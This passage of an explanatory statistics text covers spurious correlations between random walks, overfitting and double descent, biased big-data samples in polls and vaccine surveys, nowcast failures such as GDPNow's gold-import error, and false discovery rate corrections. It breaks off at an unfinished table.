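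Ginsberg and colleagues also scored each query in nine regions, which made chance matches harder to find. If the regions had been independent, the effective number of records would have been about 120 rather than 13, and the best chance match would have fallen back to about 0.5. But winter comes to all the regions together, so they were not independent, and the effective number was somewhere between 13 and 120. Pure noise would not have produced a list of 45 queries that all concerned illness, so chance matches were probably a smaller problem for Flu Trends than the shared winter season.

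### Why longer series do not cure nonsense correlations

With an autocorrelation of 0.9, adding more weeks still helps, but more slowly. *Exact and asymptotic distribution theory for the empirical correlation* (2023) notes that the correlation between two independent series of this kind approaches zero as they get longer. A random walk drifts, and its autocorrelation is effectively 1, so Bartlett's formula gives it zero effective records, however long the series.

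Yule, who reported the correlation between church weddings and deaths, also found in 1926 experiments that unrelated random walks were often strongly correlated. Granger and Newbold showed in 1974 that economists' regressions had the same problem. When they fitted one simulated random walk to another, independent one, the usual test for a link was significant at the 5% level about three times in four. Phillips proved in 1986 that longer series do not solve the problem.

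Ernst, Shepp and Wyner derived an exact expression for the size of the effect 91 years after Yule's paper. *Nonsense nonlinear correlations between independent random walks* (Zhu and Xie, 2026) reports that the correlation between two long independent random walks has a variance of 0.2405, which means a standard deviation of about 0.49. Correlations of 0.5 or −0.5 between unrelated random walks are therefore ordinary. For 5,000 independent records, the standard deviation would be only about 0.014.

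A longer record does not reduce chance correlations between random walks, because a longer walk looks like a shorter one on a larger scale. Shrinking a 400-week walk by a factor of four in time and two in height produces a walk that behaves statistically like a 100-week one. Rescaling does not change a correlation, so 400-week walks produce the same spread of correlations as 100-week walks. *Nonsense rank correlations between independent random walks* (Xie and Zhu, 2026) makes this argument for continuous paths. Extra weeks add swings that tend to cancel out when a series keeps returning to a fixed average, but in a random walk they add larger, slower swings, and two such swings nearly always line up or oppose each other.

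Zhu and Xie simulated pairs of independent random walks and measured their distance correlation, which ranges from 0 to 1 and also detects curved relationships. The average was 0.51 with 50 records and 0.50 with 5,000. For the individual steps of the same walks, it fell from 0.24 to 0.025. This suggests comparing the changes from week to week instead of the levels. In real data, however, weekly changes contain proportionally more measurement noise, which can hide a weak but genuine link.

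Significance tests on independent random walks give more false findings as the series get longer. With 2,000 records, a pair passes the usual 5% test for Spearman's rank correlation, which uses only the order of the values, whenever its coefficient is further than 0.044 from zero. According to Xie and Zhu, the coefficients for long independent random walks have a standard deviation of 0.47, so more than nine pairs in ten will pass. As records accumulate, the threshold keeps shrinking but the spread of the coefficients doesn't, so the chance of a false finding approaches 100%.

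A common way to check a correlation between two time series is to shuffle one many times and count how often the shuffled versions match the other series as well as the original does. Yuan and Shou (2024) explain in *A rigorous and versatile statistical test for correlations between stationary time series* that this fails for slow-moving series because shuffling destroys the autocorrelation. The shuffled versions then match unusually badly, which makes the real correlation look more significant than it is.

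Yuan and Shou's alternative shifts a series in time without changing the order of its values. It compares the middle part of one series with stretches of the other that start up to r weeks earlier or later. B is the number of shifts, including no shift, that match at least as well as the true alignment. The test reports a link at the 5% level when B/(r + 1) is at most 0.05. Yuan and Shou prove that false positives stay below the stated rate if the shifted series is stationary, meaning that its statistical behaviour does not change over time. The proof does not cover random walks, which are not stationary, although the test did well on them in simulations. The test also gives little protection against a shared season. Flu and ski-boot searches both peak in winter, so they match better without a shift.

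### Must every large database contain false patterns?

In his *Wired* essay *The End of Theory* (2008), the magazine's editor Chris Anderson drew the opposite lesson from the growth of data, writing that "with enough data, the numbers speak for themselves". On this view, a computer can find correlations in a huge database, and people can act on them without a theory of why they hold. Anderson also credited Peter Norvig, Google's research director, with the idea that people can increasingly succeed without models. Norvig denied saying it and called it silly.

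Anderson is right that a useful predictor need not cause the outcome or come with an explanation. His suggestion that the size of a database makes its correlations trustworthy is weaker. Calude and Longo argue against it using Ramsey theory, a branch of mathematics about patterns that must appear in any large enough collection. One result they use is van der Waerden's theorem, which a clinic's records can illustrate.

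Suppose a clinic records each week as 1 if it was busy and 0 if it was quiet, and an analyst looks for three evenly spaced weeks of the same kind. The eight-week record 01100110 has none, since its quiet weeks are 1, 4, 5 and 8 and its busy weeks are 2, 3, 6 and 7. Adding a ninth week always creates a pattern, in weeks 1, 5 and 9 if it is quiet or in weeks 3, 6 and 9 if it is busy. All 512 possible nine-week records contain such a pattern, including those made by tossing a coin. Van der Waerden's theorem extends this result: for any pattern length and any number of categories, every record beyond a certain length contains such a pattern.

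Some pattern of this kind had to appear, so an analyst who finds that weeks 3, 6 and 9 were busy learns nothing from the fact that a pattern exists. The theorem shows that regularities in a large database don't necessarily mean anything.

This guarantee is much less useful as a guide to real databases, because the length needed to guarantee a pattern can be enormous. For k evenly spaced weeks, the upper limit that Calude and Longo cite is a tower of five 2s with k + 9 at the top. The mathematician Ronald Graham conjectured a far smaller limit, 2 to the power k², but even that is more than 10³⁰ weeks for a pattern of ten. Chance produces misleading patterns in much smaller databases than any theorem requires, so the formulas for the best chance match are a much better guide to databases of realistic size.

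The theorem also doesn't show whether a particular pattern will continue. Suppose the analyst predicts that weeks 12, 15, 18, 21 and 24 will be busy. If each week is equally likely to be busy or quiet, regardless of the other weeks, the chance of getting all five right is 1 in 32. Getting them all right would be decent evidence for a three-week cycle, even though the analyst first noticed the cycle in a record that was bound to contain some pattern.

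Calude and Longo argue that most correlations in large databases are spurious. They call a correlation spurious if it appears in a randomly generated database, and they count a record as random if no program much shorter than the record can produce it. Very few strings of 0s and 1s of a given length can be compressed that much, so nearly all of them are random in this sense.

The counting is correct, but it treats every possible database as equally likely, and real databases are not a random selection of strings. The paper assumes that a good compression program reduces file size by 13.6% on average, then calculates that the probability of compressing a string of 2,048 random digits by that much is below 10⁻⁸². Ordinary files must therefore contain a lot of structure that random strings lack. Weekly clinic counts do too, since they rise and fall smoothly and repeat every winter. The share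 of correlations in such data that is spurious depends on the data and on the search, and the proof does not determine it.

Succi and Coveney (2018), in *Big Data*, read the paper as proving that the ratio of true to false correlations falls steeply as data sets grow. That claim is too broad because it doesn't distinguish between adding records and adding candidates. If the health office kept its million search terms and somehow obtained ten times as many independent weeks of data, it would find fewer strong chance matches.

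Calude and Longo also examine prediction by analogy, which means finding a past moment that resembles the present and expecting the same thing to follow. By Kac's lemma, the average time a system takes to return to a given state is the inverse of that state's probability. They illustrate this with two urns, one holding 100 numbered balls and the other empty. If one ball switches urns every second, the average wait until all 100 are back in the first urn is about 2¹⁰⁰ seconds, trillions of times the age of the universe. Each variable added to the description of the present makes a close match in the past rarer, so a database with more columns needs many more rows. This is a serious problem when matching whole societies or economies, but much less of one when a few variables carry most of the information, as last week's flu figure does.

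Calude and Longo accept that data mining has succeeded in many scientific studies. They object to it only as a replacement for theory and testing.

### Do more parameters mean more overfitting?

A model's parameters are the numbers that the fitting procedure adjusts, such as the weight on each search term. The traditional advice is to use far fewer parameters than records. As a model gains parameters, its error on the data used to fit it keeps falling, but its error on new data falls at first and then rises as the model starts to fit noise.

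Large neural networks often break this rule. They can have far more parameters than training examples, fit those examples almost perfectly and still predict new ones well. As a model grows, its error on new data falls, then climbs to a peak where the model has just enough parameters to fit every training example exactly. With further growth, the error falls again, sometimes below its first low point. Belkin, Hsu and colleagues named this pattern double descent in 2019.

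At the peak, typically only one set of weights fits all the records, including their noise, and those weights often have to be extreme. A larger model can fit the records in many ways, and common training methods tend to find one with small weights. The peak's position depends on both the number of records and the number of parameters. In *Deep Double Descent*, Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019) found cases where adding training examples moved a model closer to its peak and made it worse.

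A perfect fit to noise can be harmless. Suppose one week's count was 10 visits too high by accident, and the model must fit that error exactly using spare columns of random values, each either +1 or −1. With one spare column, the weight has to be 10 or −10, and every later forecast will be off by 10 visits. With 10,000 spare columns, the smallest weights that fit the error are 0.001 in size. Their contributions mostly cancel in later weeks, so the forecast is off by only about 0.1 visits.

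Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2020) called this benign overfitting and worked out when it occurs in linear models. Roughly, the data need a few strong directions that carry the real signal and a very large number of weak ones that can absorb the noise. If a real predictor is just one of 10,000 columns of the same strength, the fit spreads its effect across all of them and mostly loses it. The theory also assumes that records are independent and that new data are of the same kind as the old, and weekly health data often don't meet these assumptions.

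Searching millions of columns for the best match concentrates the noise instead of spreading it, because the search picks the column that happened to fit the noise best and gives it a large weight. The number of parameters in a finished model can therefore be a poor guide to overfitting. ARGO had more weights than weeks of data and still predicted well. The final formula of Google Flu Trends had only two fitted numbers, but Google had chosen its queries by fitting 450 million models.

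## Why do nowcasts built on very large data sets break down?

A good fitting method can reduce errors from chance matches, but nowcasts also break down for two reasons that neither better fitting nor more data will remove. First, the people who supply the data may differ from the population the nowcast describes. Second, the link between the data and the target may change after the model is fitted. Both problems are easy to miss in a very large data set, because the usual margin of error shrinks as responses accumulate, even if the estimate is far from the truth.

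### How far off is an unrepresentative sample?

Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, gives an exact formula for the error. If n people out of a population of N are in the data, then

sample average − population average = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ

Here f is n/N, the share of the population in the data. The standard deviation σ measures how much the quantity varies across the whole population, and for a yes-or-no question it is at most 0.5. The data defect correlation, ρ, is the correlation across the population between a person's value and whether that person is in the data (1 if so, 0 if not). If people with high values are more likely to be in the data, ρ is positive and the sample average is too high.

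The formula is an algebraic identity, so it holds however the data were collected, as long as the recorded answers are true. Random sampling keeps ρ very close to zero, typically within about 1/√N, which is 0.00007 for the 231.6 million Americans who were eligible to vote in 2016. Other ways of collecting data don't guarantee this. Researchers can't calculate ρ from the sample alone, because everyone in it took part. They have to wait for a reliable figure for the whole population, such as an election result.

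Meng's main example is the 2016 US presidential election. He guessed that all the late polls together had reached at most 1% of eligible voters, or about 2.3 million people. From a large election survey he estimated that ρ was about −0.005 for supporting Donald Trump. In an evenly split electorate, the error would be

−0.005 × √(0.99/0.01) × 0.5 ≈ −0.025

The combined polls would therefore put Trump at 47.5% instead of 50%, with a conventional margin of error below 0.1 points.

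A random sample of 400 people would do about as well. Its typical error is σ divided by the square root of its size, and setting that equal to the error in Meng's identity gives the effective sample size:

n_eff ≈ f / ((1 − f) × ρ²) = 0.01 / (0.99 × 0.000025) ≈ 404

Here, a correlation as small as −0.005 means that about 0.95% of Trump's supporters answered a poll, compared with 1.05% of everyone else. If pollsters doubled those rates to 1.9% and 2.1%, Trump's share in the data would still be 47.5%, and only the margin of error would shrink. Meng calls this the Big Data Paradox: more data makes us surer of a wrong estimate.

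Size does help once the data cover most of the population. With the same ρ and 80% of the population, the effective sample size would be 160,000. Meng would probably trust administrative records covering 80% of a population over a 1% survey with a 60% response rate, but he is much less sure about records covering 50%. Search and social media data rarely come with reliable information about whom they cover.

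Pollsters try to correct the imbalance by giving more weight to answers from under-represented groups. This works if the people in each group who respond resemble those who do not. Meng argues that weighting often reduces the error but almost never brings ρ down to the level of a random sample, because nobody knows each person's true chance of responding.

The same bias persisted eight years later. In *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll*, Chooi (2026) examined a 2024 election survey of 60,000 Americans chosen to resemble the adult population, using the data before final weighting. For Trump, the correlation ρ averaged −0.0044 among all respondents and −0.0030 after a correction for turnout. Chooi calculated that the 4,222 respondents in Texas were as informative as 19 randomly chosen people, and the 88 in Wyoming as informative as 17. Those figures include respondents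 who did not vote, so they exaggerate how badly the survey represented actual voters. Even with the turnout-corrected correlation, the Texas sample would be no more informative than about 40 randomly chosen people.

### Three surveys of vaccination

In the spring of 2021, three online surveys asked American adults whether they had received a COVID-19 vaccine. The CDC was also counting first doses, so researchers could measure the surveys' errors directly. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared the surveys with the CDC's count.

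| Survey | Typical number of responses | Error in mid-May 2021 (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Delphi-Facebook | 250,000 a week | 17 |
| Census Household Pulse | 75,000 a wave | 14 |
| Axios-Ipsos | 1,000 a wave | 4.2 |

The smallest survey was the most accurate. Its 95% confidence intervals contained the CDC figure in 10 of 11 waves, while those of the two large surveys almost never did. Bradley and colleagues estimated that the Facebook survey's effective sample size was below 10 in April. A random sample of ten people typically misses by about 16 percentage points, roughly the Facebook survey's error.

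Axios-Ipsos recruited its panel by post and gave tablets and internet access to members who had none. The Facebook survey invited active Facebook users and did not weight by education or race. Even after weighting, it under-represented adults without a college degree, who were less likely to be vaccinated, by nearly 20 points. This can only be part of the explanation, because the Household Pulse did weight by education and race and was still 14 points too high. Axios-Ipsos also worded its question differently, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of sampling.

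The Facebook survey's designers defended it in *Big data, big problems* (Reinhart and Tibshirani, 2021). They accept that it overestimated vaccination, but they had built it to detect local outbreaks and changes over time, and a constant bias does little harm to either. They calculate that a random national sample would have needed nearly 4,000 people on 27 March, and 15,000 to 20,000 by summer, to rank the states by vaccination rate as accurately as the survey did. The same survey can therefore have an effective sample size of ten for estimating a national average and thousands for ranking states.

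The argument about rankings is convincing, but the one about trends is weaker. Reinhart and Tibshirani note that within nearly every state, the survey's estimates and the official figures had a high rank correlation over time. But the share of people who have ever had a first dose can only rise, so almost any other rising series would also correlate strongly with it. The survey's error grew from a few points in January to 17 in May, so it overstated the increase by more than ten points. The survey's questions about illness support their case better, because the share of respondents who knew someone sick often tracked reported COVID-19 cases more closely than some indicators based on medical claims did.

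The problem also occurs outside the United States. *Exploring the big data paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* (2023) compared two surveys in India with official records and found that the one with a median of 25,000 responses was less accurate on first vaccine doses than the one with 2,700.

### Can tweets predict elections?

The same problem is worse in Twitter data, because people choose whether to post about politics and can post as often as they like. In *Predicting Elections with Twitter*, Tumasjan, Sprenger and colleagues analysed more than 100,000 tweets from before the 2009 German federal election and reported that each party's share of mentions closely matched its share of the vote. The average error across six parties was 1.65 percentage points, nearly as low as that of the polls.

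Jungherr, Jürgens and Schoen (2011), in *Why the Pirate Party Won the German Election of 2009*, repeated the study by Tumasjan and colleagues with their own collection of tweets. Using the same six parties and dates, they got an average error of 1.51 points. When they added the Pirate Party, which had enthusiastic supporters online, the average error rose above nine points, because the party received 34.8% of the mentions but only 2.1% of the votes. Tumasjan and colleagues had included only parties that won seats in parliament, without giving a rule for the choice. If they left out the Pirates because polls gave the party no chance, their method depended on polls even though it was supposed to rival them.

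The error also depended on which days of tweets were included. Tumasjan and colleagues stopped collecting tweets eight days before the vote. When Jungherr and colleagues extended the period to election day, the error for the original six parties rose from 1.51 to 2.13 points. When they used only the last three days of the original period, it was 3.34 points.

*A meta-analysis of state-of-the-art electoral prediction from Twitter data* (Gayo-Avello, 2012) reviewed 14 attempts to predict elections and found that half had succeeded. Most of the elections were in the United States, where sitting candidates win about nine times in ten, so this is a poor record. The paper also compared the predicted vote shares with a baseline that repeats the previous election's result. The table gives average errors in percentage points. "Sentiment" means software also judged whether each tweet was favourable.

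| Election | Same as last time | Tweet counts | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| US president, 2008 | 5.86 | 15.87 | 13.10 |
| Germany, 2009 | 3.75 | 1.65 | – |
| US races, 2010 | 8.85 | 17.12 | 7.58 |
| Ireland, 2011 | 6.26 | 5.58 | 3.67 |
| Singapore, 2011 | 3.36 | 5.23 | – |
| Dutch senate, 2011 | 2.38 | 0.89 | 2.00 |

Tweet counts beat the baseline in three out of six elections. Sentiment beat it in three out of four, but the Irish and Dutch versions also used opinion polls. Correcting for users' ages in the 2008 data reduced the sentiment error from 13.10 to 11.61 points, still about twice the baseline's. The software was right 88.8% of the time when it labelled a tweet as supporting Barack Obama, but 17.7% of the time for John McCain, so more tweets would not have made its mistakes cancel out.

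None of these results came from a prediction made before the vote. A companion survey, *I Wanted to Predict Elections with Twitter* (Gayo-Avello, 2012), found no paper that had predicted a future result. Researchers could choose parties, dates and methods after seeing who had won, and failures were less likely to be published. *140 Characters to Victory?* (2015) still found mixed results and no agreed method.

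### When the link between data and target changes

A representative source can also fail if its relationship to what it predicts changes. Suppose a city's health office learns from two years of data that there are two searches for "fever" per clinic visit, and it estimates visits by halving the searches. If news stories or search suggestions double the searches each patient makes, the estimate doubles while the number of visits stays the same, much as probably happened with Google Flu Trends. The ratio would also change if a new rule told clinics to report only patients with a positive test, because the official count would fall without any change in illness. Ten more years of data from before the change would not help, because they would only make the office more certain of the old ratio.

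In 2020 the pandemic moved the economy far outside the range of the data economists had used to build their nowcasts. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York ran a weekly nowcast of gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything a country produces. Its model condensed many economic series into a few factors, each summarising series that tend to rise and fall together. For the second quarter of 2020, its estimate was −13.7%, while the first official figure was −32.9%, according to FXStreet's *NY Fed's GDP Nowcast for Q3 2020 rises to 16.8%* (2020). Both are annualised rates, which show how much GDP would change if the quarter's pace lasted a year.

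Two Federal Reserve models disagreed by 21 percentage points about the size of the record rebound in the third quarter. ForexLive's *Atlanta Fed and NY Fed GDP estimates are so far apart* reported that in early October the New York model showed growth of 14.1% and the Atlanta model 35.3%. In September, Axios (2020) had attributed the gap to how the models weighted public data. Atlanta's responded more to business surveys, while New York's emphasized trade more, and trade looked bad because the country was importing more from China, including medical equipment. The first official estimate was 33.1%, much closer to Atlanta's figure.

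The New York Fed suspended its nowcast in September 2021 and later rebuilt it, according to *The New York Fed Staff Nowcast 2.0* (Almuzara, Baker and colleagues, 2023). A standard nowcasting model assumes that shocks are always roughly the same size, so a few months like those in 2020 can distort all its estimated relationships. Finadium's *New York Fed relaunches “nowcast” model for economic indicators* reports that the new model allows volatility to change over time and can treat an extreme value as an outlier instead of as evidence about how the economy normally works.

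Forecasts of COVID-19 cases broke down at turning points. Lopez and colleagues (2024) evaluated about 9.7 million forecasts of weekly US cases, which 24 teams submitted between August 2020 and December 2021. Most models beat, on average, a baseline that repeated the latest weekly count. But they did worst when cases were changing quickly, which is when hospitals most need a forecast. During the growth phases of the winter 2020, Delta and Omicron waves, fewer than half of the outcomes fell inside the forecasters' 95% ranges.

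Search and social media data are changing again as people turn to AI systems for answers. Someone who once made three searches about a fever may now read an AI summary after the first and stop, or ask a chatbot and make none. In 2025 the Pew Research Center reported that US users ended their browsing session on 26% of Google result pages with an AI summary, compared with 16% of pages without one. The summaries may not have caused the difference, because Google shows them more often for some kinds of question than others, but the figures suggest that the number of searches per illness may be falling. If it is, a nowcast fitted to older data would underestimate illness.

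Nowcasts can also break down when researchers lose access to data. Twitter ended free access to its data interface in 2023, and in 2024 Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool researchers used to follow public posts on Facebook and Instagram. The loss of a source is obvious, but a switch to a different sample of posts can shift a series without anyone noticing. Machine-written posts could shift it further, since they add apparent opinions without adding people. In 2012, Gayo-Avello found that no election study had removed spam or propaganda from its tweets, and such text is now much cheaper to produce. It is unclear how much these problems have affected existing nowcasts.

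### GDPNow and the gold bars

The Atlanta Fed publishes the workings of its GDPNow model, so the model's breakdown in early 2025 is unusually easy to trace. GDPNow estimates 13 components of GDP from public data and adds them up. On 28 February 2025, its first-quarter estimate dropped from +2.3% to −1.5% (Pendered, 2025, *GDPNow*). By 1 April it had reached its lowest point, −3.7%, according to an Atlanta Fed table.

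Much of the fall came from gold. Owners who feared new tariffs were moving bars from London to New York, often through Swiss refineries that recast them in the size the New York market accepts. *The Switch* (Higgins, 2025), an article by the economist who developed GDPNow, reports that US imports of gold bars jumped from $2.1 billion in November 2024 to $28.7 billion in January 2025. GDP measures domestic production, so statisticians subtract imports to cancel out spending on foreign goods that they counted elsewhere. Moving gold from one vault to another involves no such spending, but GDPNow still subtracted the gold imports.

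The model could not have separated out the gold on 28 February, because the early trade report released that day included gold bars in the broad category of industrial supplies and materials. The detailed figures did not come out until 6 March. That same day, the Atlanta Fed began publishing a second version of GDPNow that excluded gold from net exports. When it uses the early report, the new version excludes the whole industrial supplies category. It became the standard model on 30 April.

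The repair removed about half of the final error. *Challenges in Forecasting GDP Growth Last Quarter and This Quarter* (Higgins, 2025) gives final estimates of −2.7% for the old model and −1.5% for the adjusted one, against a first official figure of −0.3%. Most of the remaining gap concerned inventories, the stocks of goods that businesses hold. Both versions forecast that inventories would add 0.30 percentage points to growth, but the official estimate was 2.25 points. Government statisticians had made their own adjustment for the surge in imports, using information missing from the monthly data GDPNow used.

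Commentators at the time treated GDPNow as the outlier. The economics blog Calculated Risk (2025) called its estimate "likely way too low" and quoted growth estimates of 1.3% from Goldman Sachs and 1.9% from Bank of America. GDPNow's estimate on 6 March was −2.4%, which was 2.1 points below the first official figure. Goldman's estimate was 1.6 points above that figure and Bank of America's was 2.2 points above it. The banks were right about the gold, but their early March estimates were not much more accurate overall.

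GDPNow is usually far more accurate than it was that quarter. According to Higgins, its final estimates missed by an average of 0.51 points between 2014 and 2019, and by 0.65 points from the start of 2021 to the first quarter of 2025. The second average uses the gold-adjusted estimate for that last quarter, and would be about 0.72 with the old model's estimate.

### Why revised data flatter a model

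Official figures change after publication as late reports arrive and statisticians correct their methods. The US government, for example, scheduled three revisions of its inventory figures for the first quarter of 2025, in May, June and September. A sound backtest bases each simulated prediction on the data vintage for that date, which is the data set as it stood at the time.

A model can benefit from hindsight in a test even if it uses no data for periods after the forecast date, because later knowledge may have changed the old data or the model's design. Suppose someone uses today's database to test how the new version of GDPNow would have forecast on 28 February 2025. The database now lists January's gold imports separately, so the test can subtract them, which nobody could have done from official US data until 6 March. The estimate then falls by much less than it did at the time. The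 test would also include a correction that Higgins made only after the failure.

Revisions can also make a fitted model less accurate in live use. Suppose a health office's first count for a week is usually about 3,600 visits and grows to 4,100 once late reports come in. A model fitted to final counts predicts that each week's visits will be close to the previous week's. In live use, the office has only the first count of 3,600 to put into the model, so the estimate is about 12% too low, an error that wouldn't appear in a backtest on final counts.

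The choice of target also matters. A team might predict the first official release, because markets react to it, or the final figure, because it is closer to the truth. Bradley and colleagues faced a similar problem because the CDC's vaccination counts also rose as late reports arrived. When they repeated their analysis assuming the official counts were off by 5% or 10%, the large surveys still did badly.

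### Testing for a forecast breakdown

Every model has bad weeks, so someone has to decide when errors are too large to be bad luck. Giacomini and Rossi (2005), in *Detecting and Predicting Forecast Breakdowns*, define a forecast breakdown as performance on new data that is significantly worse than performance on the data used for fitting. The user chooses a measure of loss, such as the size of the error or its square. For a model fitted only once, whose losses are independent from week to week, the test statistic is

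t = (L_new − L_fit) / (s × √(1/m + 1/n))

L_fit is the average loss over the m weeks used for fitting, L_new is the average over the n weeks since then, and s is the standard deviation of the weekly losses. A value above about 1.64 indicates a breakdown at the 5% level. If large errors tend to occur in consecutive weeks, the calculation needs a larger s.

Suppose a clinic model missed by an average of 300 visits over the 104 weeks used to fit it, with a standard deviation of 200, and has missed by an average of 400 since. After 8 new weeks, t is 1.36, which is too low to signal a breakdown. After 13 weeks at the same level, t is 1.70, which is high enough. The office could therefore use a model whose errors have grown by a third for about three months before the test detects the change.

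*A New Approach for Detecting Shifts in Forecast Accuracy* (Chiu, Hayes and colleagues, 2018) criticises common tests for limiting false alarms so strictly that they often miss real breakdowns in small samples. It proposes setting the threshold according to how much harm a missed breakdown would do. A health office that can easily recheck its model should accept a false-alarm rate above the usual 5%.

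Refitting the model during the test can hide a breakdown, because the fitting data then include weeks after the change, which raise the average loss used as the benchmark. *Testing for changes in forecasting performance* therefore recommends fitting the model only once for the test, even if the live version is refitted every week.

A positive result can have several causes. The relationship may have changed, but an overfitted model will do worse on new data even if the relationship is stable, and an outbreak can make the target harder for any model to predict. Rossi (2022), in *Forecasting in the Presence of Instabilities*, warns that a change in a model's underlying relationships is neither necessary nor sufficient for its forecasting performance to change. Running the same test on a simple baseline helps separate these cases. If the baseline's errors have grown just as much, the period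 was probably hard to predict. The test cannot detect a model that was bad from the beginning, because it compares the model only with its own past performance.

### Does combining sources and refitting solve the problem?

Regularly correcting a nowcast with recent official data often works. ARGO, a flu model that combines search data with recent official figures and is refitted every week, avoided most of the error that discredited Google Flu Trends in 2012–13. Similar corrections can work for unrepresentative samples. Chooi used the average ρ from the 2016 election survey to estimate the bias in the 2024 survey, then subtracted it. This correction used only information available before the election and reduced the typical error in Trump's estimated share of a state's vote from 13 percentage points to 5.

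That correction worked because the bias was similar in both elections, and Chooi warns that it might be different next time. The bias did change in Facebook's vaccine survey, where ρ rose during the spring of 2021, so a correction based on January's error would have removed only a few of the 17 points of error in May.

Combining sources helps only if the good ones get enough weight. Pooling the 250,000 weekly Facebook responses with the 1,000 from Axios-Ipsos and counting every response equally would still have given an estimate about 17 points too high. Meng's identity implies that a small, representative source should count for far more than its size suggests. One sensible approach is to take the national level from the small survey and the differences between states from the large one, because the small survey cannot measure those differences precisely.

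Refitting also takes time to work. Ten weeks after a sudden change, a model fitted to the latest 104 weeks still gets 90% of its data from the old conditions. A shorter window adapts faster but leaves less data to average out the noise. ARGO partly avoids this trade-off because its formula includes the latest official figures, so its estimate starts from a recent level even before its weights have adjusted. This depends on reliable figures arriving soon, as they do for flu, where the CDC publishes data weekly. A pollster may wait four years for the next presidential result.

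Refitting GDPNow could not have prepared it for the gold shipments, because its data contained nothing like them. The gold series in the main monthly trade report had never exceeded $9 billion in 35 years. But the press was already reporting the shipments, and Swiss export figures showed $17.2 billion of gold leaving for the United States in January. The Swiss figures often come out a week or more before the early US trade report. Higgins could repair the model within a week because he knew from sources outside its data what the imports were.

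## How are false discoveries counted and corrected for?

Suppose a program tests 10,000 candidate predictors of some outcome, of which 100 actually predict it, and keeps every candidate with a p-value below 0.05. If its tests have 80% power, meaning they detect a real predictor 80% of the time, it will keep about 80 of the 100. It will also keep about 495 of the other 9,900, because 5% of unrelated candidates pass by chance. Of the 575 "discoveries", 86% are false.

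The false discovery rate is the expected share of false findings among all the findings declared, which here is about 86%. People often confuse it with the 5% threshold, which is the share of unrelated candidates that pass. Ioannidis (2005), in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, gave a formula that connects the two:

chance that a finding is true = (1 − β)R / [(1 − β)R + α]

R is the number of real relationships tested for each unrelated one, 1 − β is the power, and α is the threshold. With R = 100/9,900, the formula gives 14%, the same as the count. If half the candidates were real, it would give 94%. At this power and threshold, a finding is more likely true than false only if there is at least one real predictor for every 16 unrelated ones. A short list of search terms suggested by doctors might meet that condition, but a list of a million terms on every subject almost certainly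 doesn't.

Ioannidis also added a term for bias, u, the share of analyses that would otherwise have found nothing but are reported as findings. If u is 10%, the program's list grows to about 82 real predictors and 1,436 false ones, and the chance that a finding is true falls to about 5%.

### Are most published findings false?

Ioannidis applied the formula to typical kinds of research and concluded that most published findings are false. The estimated share of true findings ranged from 85% for large, well-run randomized trials to about 0.1% for searches through thousands of genes.

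Goodman and Greenland (2007) made the main objection in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False: Problems in the Analysis*, where they called the argument partly circular. Studies ended with a 50% or better chance of being right only if Ioannidis had given them at least a 50% chance to begin with. They blamed the bias term and his treating all p-values below 0.05 as equally strong evidence, although 0.001 is much stronger evidence than 0.04. In the example above, a threshold of 0.001 would let through about 31 real predictors and 10 false ones, so only about a quarter of the findings would be false.

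Ioannidis (2007), in *Author's Reply to Goodman and Greenland*, answered that the formula works with any threshold, and that almost half of the positive findings in recent observational studies had p-values between 0.01 and 0.05. The two sides disagree about what to put into the formula for medicine, not about the formula itself, and data can help settle that disagreement.

Significant p-values spread evenly between 0 and 0.05 when there is no real effect and bunch near zero when there is one, so the distribution of published p-values can be used to estimate how many findings are false. *Empirical estimates suggest most published medical research is true* (Jager and Leek, 2013) used this method to estimate that 14% of the positive results in the abstracts of five leading medical journals were false. *Estimating the false discovery risk of (randomized) clinical trials in medical journals*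 (Schimmack and Bartoš, 2023) allowed for the journals' preference for positive results and put the maximum for clinical trials at 13%, with a range of 8% to 21%. For clinical trials in leading journals, these figures are strong evidence against the claim that most published findings are false. They provide little reassurance about searches of open data, because a clinical trial usually tests one treatment that researchers already had reason to believe in.

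Schimmack and Bartoš use a formula that also works for a program searching open data. If D is the share of all tests that pass, the false discovery rate can be at most

(1 − D)/D × α/(1 − α)

In the example, 575 of the program's 10,000 candidates passed, so D is 0.0575 and the maximum is 86%. This calculation requires a record of every test, but it doesn't require knowing how many predictors are real.

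### Stricter thresholds

The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests. With 10,000 tests, a candidate needs a p-value below 0.05/10,000, or 0.000005. This keeps the chance of even one false discovery at or below 5%, because 10,000 chances of 0.000005 add up to 0.05. The guarantee holds even when the tests are related, as when many search terms are near-duplicates.

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, published in 1995, is less strict. It allows some false discoveries but limits their expected share of all discoveries to a chosen level, q. The user sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last rank k at which the p-value is at most k × q/m, and keeps every candidate up to and including that rank. The table shows an invented example with ten search terms and q = 0.05.

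| Rank | p-value | Limit (rank × 0.005) | Within limit? | Kept? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.005 | yes | yes |
| 2 | 0.004 | 0.010 | yes | yes |
| 3 | 0.017 | 0.015 | no | yes |
| 4 | 0.019 | 0.020 | yes | yes |
| 5 | 0.032 | 0.025 | no | no |
| 6 | 0.045 | 0.030 | no | no |
| 7 | 0.210 | 0.035 | no | no |
| 8 | 0.380 | 0.040 | no | no |
| 9 | 0.640 | 0.045 | no | no |
| 10 | 0.870 | 0.050 | no | no |

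Six of the ten terms have p-values below 0.05. Benjamini–Hochberg keeps four of them, and Bonferroni, which applies a limit of 0.005 to every term, keeps two. Benjamini–Hochberg keeps the third term even though its p-value is above its own limit. If all ten terms were unrelated to the target, an average of 10 × 0.019 = 0.19 terms would pass a threshold of 0.019. Four terms passed, so the estimated share of false discoveries is 0.19/4, or just under 5%. At a threshold of 0.045, six terms would pass and the estimated share would be 0.45/6, or 7.5%, which is too high.

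The limit q on the false discovery rate applies to the average over many searches, so any one list may contain a larger share of false findings. The limit holds if the tests are independent or have some common kinds of positive dependence. A stricter version holds under any kind of dependence. It divides q by 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/m, which is about 9.8 for 10,000 tests.

Both corrections discard real predictors as well as false ones. The next table shows their effect on the 10,000 candidates, assuming that all 100 real predictors are equally strong and that the test statistics follow a normal distribution.

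| Rule | p-value needed | Real predictors kept | False predictors kept |
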